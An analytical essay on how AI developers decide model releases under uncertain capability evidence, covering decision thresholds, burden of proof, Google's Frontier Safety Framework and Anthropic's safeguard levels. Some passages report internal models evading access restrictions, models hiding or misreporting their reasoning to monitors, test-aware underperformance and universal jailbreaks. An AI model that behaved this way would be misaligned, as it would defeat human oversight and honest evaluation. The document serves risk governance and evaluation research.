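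This strengthens the case for a limited release, but such a release provides less evidence about misuse. Suppose one potential user in 10,000 would attempt something catastrophic. A random group of fifty would have only a 0.5% chance of including such a person, and a group vetted for trustworthiness would have a smaller chance. Their good behaviour would therefore tell the company almost nothing about how the public would behave. Skilled users in the group could still discover what the model can do, which would help a company that is unsure of the model's capabilities. When OpenAI restricted access to Astra's full cyber capabilities in September 2026, it could hope to learn more about those capabilities than about how criminals would use them.

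OpenAI had tried a different kind of gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company worried that people would use it to produce disinformation and spam, so it published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile it studied misuse with outside researchers, and by November it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

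OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps, because it was publishing the weights. Starting with the least capable versions reduced the risk. But people may ignore a small model and misuse a larger one, so the lack of early misuse was weak evidence about the full version. Waiting also became less valuable once others could produce similar models. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a replication of the full model. After that, OpenAI could no longer keep this level of capability out of circulation by withholding its own version.

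### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". According to the 2026 edition, policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for stronger evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

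Entrenchment is a worry because it makes rules hard to reverse. A premature rule does much less damage if a government can easily repeal it, just as a premature release does less damage if a company can withdraw the model. Governments can sometimes ease the dilemma by adopting measures that expire unless renewed, or by requiring developers to collect and share the missing evidence. But the dilemma remains, because even a temporary rule is a burden while it lasts, and some harms may come too fast for anyone to correct a mistake.

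Waiting is also useful only if it is likely to produce evidence that could change the decision. A regulator who postpones a rule until more is known should be able to say which study would settle the question, who is running it and when it will finish. If nobody is running such a study, the regulator will face the same choice next year with little new evidence and more capable models.

### Withheld models that remain in use

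Staff often use unreleased models, and may keep using them even if the company never releases them, so the payoff of withholding a model may not be zero, as the release case assumes. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees at the two companies doubt that their most powerful unreleased models are safe to release. According to her sources, people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

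Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who may not represent their colleagues. But some of the evidence that internal models can be dangerous is public. She notes that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026), a Greek news report, describes further incidents in which the companies' models got around access restrictions. Anthropic said that its own incidents had limited impact and didn't affect customer data, but its spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

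To include this in the release case, we need to separate two meanings of "withhold". The company could seal the model so that nobody uses it, which would have a payoff of zero, or it could keep the model from the public but let its own staff use it. Suppose internal use has a payoff of 2 units if the model is harmless and −20 if it is dangerous, perhaps because staff give it access to important systems. The expected payoff of internal use is then 0.90 × 2 + 0.10 × (−20) = −0.2, so the company would do slightly better to seal the model.

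These figures don't make release any more attractive, because a company that releases a model will normally keep using it internally too. The same −0.2 therefore applies to both choices and cancels out. Internal risk is instead a reason to restrict what the model can do inside the company, or to stop using it.

Outsiders can also benefit when a company withholds a model. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check such a proof without access to the model. Some people see a wider version of this as a compromise, in which companies keep their strongest models and offer outsiders only particular products built on them, for example in science or mathematics. Business Today, an Indian magazine, adds in its account of Mills's report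 that researchers consider even internal testing and use of these systems risky.

The company also might not learn the truth while it waits. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it to the people monitoring them. If that makes a test more likely to miss dangerous models, the company could wait for months without getting a result worth acting on, while its staff used the model every day. A developer that withholds a model to gather evidence should therefore decide separately whether its staff may use it in the meantime and which systems the model may access.

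## How strong the evidence must be, and who must supply it

The extra test in the release case can make the company more confident about its model, but never certain. At some point the managers have to stop testing and treat the model as either dangerous or harmless. They need to know how much evidence is enough for that, and who should have to produce it.

### The argument from inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't decide from the evidence alone how much evidence is enough. No amount of evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this judgement depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be. We should want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call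 the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

If Rudner is right, an evaluator who reports that a model "has not reached the threshold" has also decided, perhaps without noticing, how bad it would be if that report were wrong.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine could go either to a doctor or to a vet. The doctor needs to be surer than the vet that it contains no live virus, so a scientist who only called the batch safe or unsafe would serve one of them badly. If the scientist reports a probability, both can use it. An evaluator who followed Jeffrey would tell the company that the probability of danger is, say, 10%, and the managers could use that figure whether they planned to host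 the model or to publish its weights.

Rudner had expected this reply, and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has thereby accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%. His objection isn't very convincing, because being 10% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's own confidence.

A harder problem, which Heather Douglas raised in 2000, is that scientists make choices that depend on the consequences of error long before they have a probability to report. In one of her examples, from research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as cancerous raises the risk of overstating the danger and lowers the risk of understating it, and any probability calculated from the data depends on that choice.

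Capability tests also produce borderline results. When experts tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, its answers about nuclear threats were mostly accurate and usable but added little to what the web already offers. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) classes this as minimal help. A stricter assessor might have given more weight to the convenience of having the information in one place.

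Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good one for AI developers, because the people who test a model have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. But evaluators should report their borderline judgements along with the probability, and say how much it would change if those judgements had gone the other way.

### The decision zones

Once the company has a probability, the payoffs in the release case determine what it should do. Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold. The expected values are:

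- Release with basic safeguards: 10(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 10 − 210*p*
- Release with heavy safeguards: 7(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 7 − 12*p*
- Withhold: 0

Basic safeguards beat heavy ones when 10 − 210*p* is greater than 7 − 12*p*, or when *p* is below 3/198 (about 1.5%). Heavy safeguards beat withholding when *p* is below the 58% found earlier.

| Probability that the model is above the threshold | Best option |
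|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | Release with basic safeguards |
| 1.5% to 58% | Release with heavy safeguards |
| Above 58% | Withhold |

So the company needs to be at least 98.5% confident that the model is harmless before it relies on basic safeguards. The figure is this high because lifting restrictions gains three units if the model is harmless and loses 195 if it is dangerous. Rudner's point appears as soon as we change the damage:

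| Payoff of releasing a dangerous model with basic safeguards | Confidence needed that the model is harmless |
|---|---|
| −20 | 83% |
| −200 | 98.5% |
| −2,000 | 99.85% |

Because the middle zone is wide, the company can act without first settling every disagreement about the model. One expert might put the probability at 5% and another at 50%, but both should recommend heavy safeguards.

### "Cannot rule out" as a burden of proof

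The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A criminal court acquits a defendant who may well be guilty if the prosecution hasn't proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Developers reverse this burden when they apply heavy safeguards because they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, treating the model as dangerous until someone shows that it isn't.

Google calls its main capability thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). If it can't rule out from the evidence that a model has reached one, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar precautionary designations.

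The phrase "ruled out" gives no guidance until the company states how much confidence it requires. Finite testing never rules anything out completely, so a strict reader would restrict every model, while a relaxed reader could call almost any threshold ruled out after a few reassuring results. If the evidence so far gives a 90% probability that a model is harmless, a company that requires 85% confidence has ruled out the threshold and one that requires 95% hasn't, even though they agree on every fact about the model.

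Published frameworks rarely specify how strong the evidence must be. In biology and related fields, Google leaves this to a "holistic, expert-led decision". Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks below 25% on defining the risk a company will tolerate, because the frameworks give no measurable conditions for words like "severe" and "acceptable".

Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much evidence is produced. Suppose critics had to show that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous before the company added heavy safeguards. The company could then release its model with a 10% chance of being dangerous under basic safeguards, at an expected value of −11. It would have little reason to run the extra test, and even a flag wouldn't oblige it to act, because a flag raises the probability of danger only to 33%. If the company has to show that the model is harmless,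 it has a motive to test, because restrictions it would like to lift stay in place until it has the evidence. It also has the model, the staff and the computers, so it can produce the evidence far more cheaply than anyone else.

### Alert thresholds at Google

An alert threshold is one way to make this kind of burden more definite. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) places one slightly below each critical capability level. The gap allows for progress between tests, since a model that crosses the alert threshold might reach the critical level after a few months of further training, before the next full assessment.

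When a model triggers an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually involves more safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was set too low, but Google both sets the threshold and has an interest in releasing the model.

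Google has used an alert threshold in cybersecurity. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in the spring of 2025. Google thought a revised version might reach the critical level within months, and sped up its work on safeguards. In November, Gemini 3 Pro also passed the alert threshold. It solved 11 of the 12 hard problems in Google's first set of security challenges but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish, and Google concluded that it was still below the critical level. Google reached the same conclusion about the next version, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside record of Google's own document.

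So several models in a row fell between the two thresholds, and Google kept its cyber safeguards in place for them, which is roughly what an alert threshold is for. But because successive models all set off the alert, it no longer distinguishes one new model from the next, a problem discussed below.

In biology and chemistry, Google at first couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for longer reasoning, had reached the critical level itself. After further analysis, Google was satisfied that it hadn't. Gemini 3 Pro then did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on another, but it didn't reach even the alert threshold. Google had by then redefined that threshold to track real-world harm more closely, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of the change in status came from the new definition.

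Version 3.1 adds a new type of threshold, the tracked capability level, for harm that is "significant but not severe". Unlike an alert threshold, which gives early warning of a severe danger, a tracked level marks a smaller danger that matters in its own right. One of the two tracked levels covers models that can understand their own situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level if its abilities mean that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

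This makes the burden of proof part of the threshold's definition. Whether a model has reached the level now depends partly on how good Google's evidence is, so two companies with identical models could truthfully give different answers. One advantage is that a company that tests carelessly will find it harder to rule out the danger. But the definition still doesn't specify what level of confidence is required. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, calls it "notably vague", and the reviewer could not find which tests would determine whether a model has reached the level. The reviewer considers this arguably the most important of the tracked levels to get right.

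Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026, is the strongest model so far to go through this process. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reports that Google first gave access only to trusted cybersecurity defenders and planned to widen access as it improved the safeguards. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* notes that, according to the summary of Google's safety assessment, the assessment could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

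### Safety margins

A safety margin allows for what may be wrong with a test, whereas an alert threshold allows for what may change after it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for the possibility that a model's abilities improve after the assessment, that testers fail to draw out everything it can do, or that people get around its safeguards. Google says that its decisions about critical levels include a margin for the limits of its tests and of its models of how attacks would unfold.

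Neither the code nor Google specifies how large the margin should be. A company could calculate it from the test's typical error and the confidence it needs. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its true ability is equivalent to a score of 60, and the test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Leaving aside any other evidence, a model that scores 50 has a 16% chance of being dangerous. A company that needs 98.5% confidence would have to set its limit at about 38, a margin of 22 points. If it built a test with half the error, the margin would shrink to about 11 points. A more accurate test therefore lets a company set a higher limit while keeping the same level of confidence.

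This calculation assumes that the test errs equally in both directions. Testers who put in less effort than a determined attacker will underestimate what the model can do every time, and a margin for random error doesn't correct that. The company would have to estimate the shortfall and add it separately. It might estimate it by comparing what people got its earlier models to do after release with what its own testers had managed.

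### Risk thresholds and Bayesian networks

Both devices described so far adjust a limit on what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider limiting the risk directly in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. American aviation authorities, for example, want the chance of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

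Such a threshold would supply the missing level of confidence. Suppose a dangerous model with basic safeguards has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a regulator allows a chance of at most 0.03%. The probability that the model is dangerous must then be no higher than 0.0003/0.02, or 1.5%. I chose these numbers so that the result would match the lower boundary of the decision zones. Unlike a risk threshold, the decision zones depend on a particular model's benefits as well as its harms.

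Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the limit in advance makes motivated reasoning about acceptable risk harder, helps a company spend its safety budget consistently, and leaves engineers free to meet the limit in whatever way works best. Established risk management, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it, also starts with the limit. An organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it identifies or measures any particular risk.

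But risk estimates are still unreliable, and a company that must keep its estimate below a threshold has an incentive to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and basing release decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, with risk estimates informing those decisions but not determining them. That seems right for now. Even a rough risk threshold would force a company to explain why it considers the risk at a particular test score acceptable.

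Whether the limit applies to total or added risk also matters. Google's assessors may consider that a rival's model already offers the same ability with weaker safeguards, in which case another release adds little danger. Even if each such judgement is correct, total risk can keep growing, because ten companies can each add slightly less than the limit. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

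Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) that today's cyber thresholds rest on narrow scenarios or on capability tests alone. They propose improving the estimates with a Bayesian network, a diagram of the factors that lead to a harm, with probabilities for how each factor depends on the others. The network can combine test results, expert opinion and records of real attacks, and when one probability changes, it recalculates the rest. They illustrate the method with phishing, in which criminals trick people with fraudulent messages.

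The release case already contains a tiny network, in which the model's true ability affects the test result. A larger network could add the steps that lead from a dangerous ability to a successful attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, a 30% chance that a capable attacker then tries to use it, a 20% chance that he gets past the safeguards, and a 10% chance that his attack succeeds. Multiplying these gives a 0.06% chance of a successful attack. If testers then find a trick that doubles the attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards, the estimate doubles, even though the model's abilities, and so its position relative to any capability threshold, have not changed.

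A network still requires judgement. Nobody has good data on how many capable attackers will try, so someone has to guess, and 0.06% looks more exact than it is. The network's advantage is that a critic can see the 30% and dispute it.

### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer most openly. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and the people deciding on the release then read it. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces her otherwise.

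Industries such as energy and transport turned to safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies had been following detailed design rules, which critics said discouraged them from thinking about whether the whole system was safe. A safety case likewise requires more of an AI developer than showing that it has followed its own framework. To show that a model is safe because it is below a capability threshold, the developer would also have to argue that the threshold is in the right place.

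The simplest argument that current models are safe is that they can't cause a catastrophe even if someone wants them to. How strong the evidence for this must be depends on how much risk is acceptable. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues offer a limit of one in ten million per year on the chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If a dangerous model had a 2% chance per year of causing such an event, the developer would need enough evidence to bring the probability that its model is dangerous down to five in a million.

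The extra test in the release case lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 1.4%. Clean results from five tests of that quality would lower it to below five in a million if the tests made their errors independently, which they probably wouldn't. Suppose one dangerous model in a hundred can recognise any test and hide its abilities. Then no number of clean results could bring the probability below about 0.1%, which is 200 times too high. This is a current concern. Mowshowitz reports that Argon shows much more awareness of evaluations than before and that the effect on its results is unclear, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance in biological and similar tests. A case for a very low risk would also need to rest on safeguards or on evidence about how developers built and trained the model.

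Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, press this last point. They come from safety engineering and complain that AI researchers have borrowed only part of its method. Engineers develop a safety case from the start of a design until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests with birds and ice are one step in the argument. AI developers mostly begin their safety cases once the model exists, and argue that it is safe because they have looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues fear that the result could be "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

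Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that safety cases work, even in older industries, although most practitioners think they do. A safety case's value depends largely on who reviews it. Google requires one once a model reaches a critical capability level, and an internal body must accept it before the model is released. But the GovAI reviewer points out that Google's framework doesn't identify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree, and that outside experts take part only "as needed". Newman and colleagues note that makers of food and medicines are not the only judges of their own products. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them.

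The developer should have to supply the evidence because it can do so most cheaply, but that doesn't mean it should also decide how much is enough. How much is enough depends on how bad an error would be for people outside the company, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate body to set the limit.

### When no new model can be ruled out

One objection to precaution is that if tests can't clear any new model, every new model gets the same label and safeguards. The label then doesn't show how the models differ, and staff may come to treat it as a formality.

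"Cannot rule out" can still be the right label. If each of ten new models has a 10% chance of being dangerous, all ten belong behind heavy safeguards, and it would be odd to exempt some just to make the rule look more discriminating. But the label omits how likely the danger is. It covers both a 5% and a 55% probability, although releasing with heavy safeguards is worth 6.4 units at 5% and only 0.4 at 55%, where a little more bad news should lead the company to withhold the model. Publishing the probability, or even a range, would preserve this distinction, which matters once every model is past the lower boundary.

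Sometimes a test flags every new model, dangerous or not, so its result doesn't change the probability that a given model is dangerous. Developers can fix this by building a harder test, as Google did with its cyber challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of the old set and none of the new one. A precautionary label can also be temporary, as the case of Deep Think shows. A developer that applies one should say what evidence would justify removing it, or the label will probably stay on by default.

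### The costs of heavy safeguards

The other objection is that precaution itself does harm, for example when filters hinder people who defend computer systems. Google explicitly weighs such harm in its recommendations for protecting model weights. It recommends against very strict protection for models that greatly help cyberattackers, partly because this would harm innovation and partly because defenders can use automation too. For models that could fully automate AI research, it recommends much stricter protection despite the harm to innovation.

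The release case includes such losses. Among 1,000 models like this one, heavy safeguards lower the payoff by three units for each of the 900 harmless models, or 2,700 in total, and raise it by 195 units for each of the 100 dangerous ones, or 19,500. Heavy safeguards are therefore clearly worth having, even though nine in ten of these models don't need them.

The zone where heavy safeguards are the best option would narrow gradually at both ends as they took away more of a harmless model's benefit. If they took away six units instead of three, the zone would run from a probability of 3% to 44%. If they took away all the benefit, the zone would vanish, and the company would switch from basic safeguards to withholding the model at a probability of 4.8%. A developer can widen the zone by making its safeguards less of a burden, for example by vetting security professionals and giving them fuller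 access, as Google did with Argon.

Critics of precaution may also think the harm is exaggerated. If releasing a dangerous model with basic safeguards had a payoff of −20 instead of −200, the company should release its 10% model that way today. Further tests of the model's abilities wouldn't settle this disagreement, because these critics could accept every test result and probability the company reports and still dispute how much damage a dangerous model would do.

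## How Anthropic has acted on thresholds it could not confirm

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, with stricter safeguards than it had used before. It didn't know whether the model needed them, but applied them because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic has had the same difficulty in later models with thresholds for more advanced weapons and for AI research, and has come to rely less on test scores and more on judgement.

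### What the policy required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, shortly before the release. Its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was called CBRN-3. A model reached it if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model that reached this threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards. Until then, all of Anthropic's models had run under a looser standard, ASL-2.

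The policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic. To keep a model at ASL-2, the company had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even if outsiders improved it with widely available techniques. Anthropic had to map how the model was likely to be misused and produce strong test evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. Testers had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would and forecast how far the results might rise before the next tests.

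If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold, by applying ASL-3 and then checking that the model didn't need the next level, ASL-4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the case was good enough, and therefore how much doubt would trigger this default.

### What the tests showed

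Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 describes the planning trial that provided the most direct evidence. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53, which Anthropic calls "uplift".

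| Test | Anthropic's marks | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Below 0.50 rules the threshold out; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Second long virology task | Same as above | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | Concern from 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

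Strictly, Opus 4 passed the planning trial, because its ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close. This was reasonable with such small groups, since the ratio would have risen to about 2.9 if the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. No result could have reached the higher threshold, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much as the internet group's.

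The remaining evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored above the upper mark on one virology task and between the marks on the other. On the weapons questions it did slightly worse than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also saw errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Everyone in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake.

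The marks left Anthropic a lot of room for judgement on Sonnet 4. Both of the model's virology scores fell in the middle zone, which called for further evaluation under Anthropic's scheme. But its uplift was much lower than Opus 4's, and Deloitte found it similar to Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic considered the threshold ruled out and released the model under ASL-2. No single score separated Sonnet 4 from Opus 4. The officers weighed all the evidence and found the case for safety good enough only for Sonnet 4.

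None of these tests showed whether a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic said it was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, and how uplift on a written plan translates into real-world uplift.

### What the designation changed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the biggest change for users, a set of filters. Separate language models read what users send and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of material useful for biological weapons. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences, because someone making a weapon would need many exchanges over a long time. It also offered rewards for reports of such jailbreaks, and planned to train the filters against new ones within days or weeks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions, as Anthropic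 had planned in 2024.

Other measures protected the model's weights from theft. Anthropic limited how much data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain kinds of access. But it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard just before applying it. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the 14 May version of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

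Anthropic had chosen these safeguards before it had the final results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to apply ASL-3 to its next top model whether or not it had established a need, partly to be ready and partly to start learning from practice. Its policy then required ASL-3 by default once the officers found the evidence for safety insufficient. Anthropic had used the threshold to decide what to prepare for, but never had to determine whether Opus 4 had crossed it.

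The choice also had fairly small drawbacks. Anthropic expected the filters to require a moderate amount of extra computing and to block legitimate requests only within a narrow range of topics, and it reserved the right to switch them off if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. In the release case, heavy safeguards are the best option for any probability of danger between 1.5% and 58%. If Anthropic's position was at all similar, it didn't need a precise estimate of that probability.

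### The undefined level above

The default worked because ASL-3 already existed. For the next weapons threshold, CBRN-4, Anthropic's policy stated only that the company expected to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it promised to describe in a future update before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold. CBRN-4 covered substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, describes such help as raising a second-tier national programme to the level of a first-tier one.

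If Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had reached the CBRN-4 threshold, it would have to treat the model as having passed it. Nobody had written down the safeguards for that threshold, so Anthropic could not have shown that it met the standard, and its policy would have required it to restrict the model. This was hardly an issue for Opus 4, which did no better than Sonnet 3.7 on several of the relevant tests. An outside expert also thought Opus 4 was unlikely to help specialists much with new weapons.

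Opus 4.5 was harder to clear. In a trial with experts, it was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models. Participants scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors, but still made enough for their protocols to fail. Anthropic determined that the model was below CBRN-4, but admitted that the rule-out was "less clear" than it would have liked. This was partly because the company had limited access to information about state weapons programmes, so it didn't know which abilities they lacked or how much a model would have to supply.

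In May, doubt about whether Opus 4 had passed CBRN-3 was enough to trigger the default, but in November Anthropic expressed doubt about whether Opus 4.5 had passed CBRN-4 and didn't trigger it. The evidence may justify the difference, since unworkable protocols are a good sign that a model is below a threshold, and "less clear" may still have been clear enough. But Anthropic didn't publish how confident it had to be for either decision, so outsiders can't check whether it applied the same standard. Treating Opus 4 as dangerous meant switching on filters that were ready, while treating Opus 4.5 as past CBRN-4 could have kept it off the market. The officers, whose judgement decided the November case, were therefore under much more pressure than in May to find the evidence sufficient.

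### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it admitted that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. It described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests wasn't a strong argument that the risk was high.

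The zone exists because most of Anthropic's tests could rule out a dangerous capability but not confirm one. A "rule-out" test measures something an attacker's assistant would need, such as knowledge of virology. A model that fails probably lacks the dangerous capability, but one that passes may still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. To confirm that a model can do so, Anthropic needs a "rule-in" test, which is harder to pass and usually involves people trying to do the work with and without the model. The company noted that more powerful models are available by the time such a study is finished.

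Anthropic said that it had supported an extensive "wet lab" trial, in which people handle real biological materials, and that the results remained ambiguous. It didn't name the trial. In the same month, Hong and co-authors published a randomised wet-lab trial with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. Of the participants who had AI help, 5.2% succeeded on the main outcome, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The timing and type of study fit Anthropic's description but don't establish that this was the trial the company supported.

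The result is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but very imprecise. If the two groups were about the same size, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. By a rough calculation, numbers this small are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to nearly tripling it. Narrowing that range would take many more participants or an easier task. By February Anthropic had already released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so even a precise answer would have been about older models.

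When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it could still act by assuming that it had, but persuading others to act was harder. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to urge other developers and governments to act, and "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for that. It also doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. As an example, it cited a finding by RAND, a research institute, that meeting the strictest of RAND's standards for protecting model weights was "currently not possible".

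Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that would make them easy to satisfy, but rejected this as against the spirit of the policy. Instead, it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. The rewrite also dropped its commitment to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

### CB-1 and CB-2

By September 2026 Anthropic was using two new thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that a model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

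Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos. Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities and, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2.

Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5, which it treats as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological tests. It also hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in the earlier model, and these limited its ability to substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

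Anthropic had said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold, and later judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached it. The wording had also changed, so the two findings aren't strictly comparable. The new judgement made little practical difference, because Anthropic had kept strong biological filters on its leading models since May 2025. A finding that Opus 5.5 lacked CB-1 capabilities would have mattered mainly as a reason to lift restrictions.

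Anthropic decided the CB-2 question by judgement, but it based its argument on particular things the models do badly. This makes the argument easier to test than a general impression that a model isn't expert enough, because a later model that does those things well will undermine it. Outsiders could apply the test themselves if Anthropic stated in advance which weaknesses it regards as disqualifying.

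### AI research: from benchmarks to staff opinion

In 2025 Anthropic's first threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 security and a written argument that the model was unlikely to do serious harm by pursuing its own goals. Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached the threshold by showing that it fell short of an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

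The benchmarks for that checkpoint soon became less useful. One of them, from METR, required a model to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic had decided it could rule out that a model had reached the checkpoint if the model succeeded in fewer than 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or 33%, and Anthropic retired the test. On a set of 42 difficult software problems, Opus 4 solved 16.6 on average, below the threshold of half. Results on harder research tasks were mixed. For example, the model made one piece of code run about 73 times faster but fell short of an expert's fourfold speed-up in training a small language model. Anthropic also asked its researchers, who all agreed that Opus 4 couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job.

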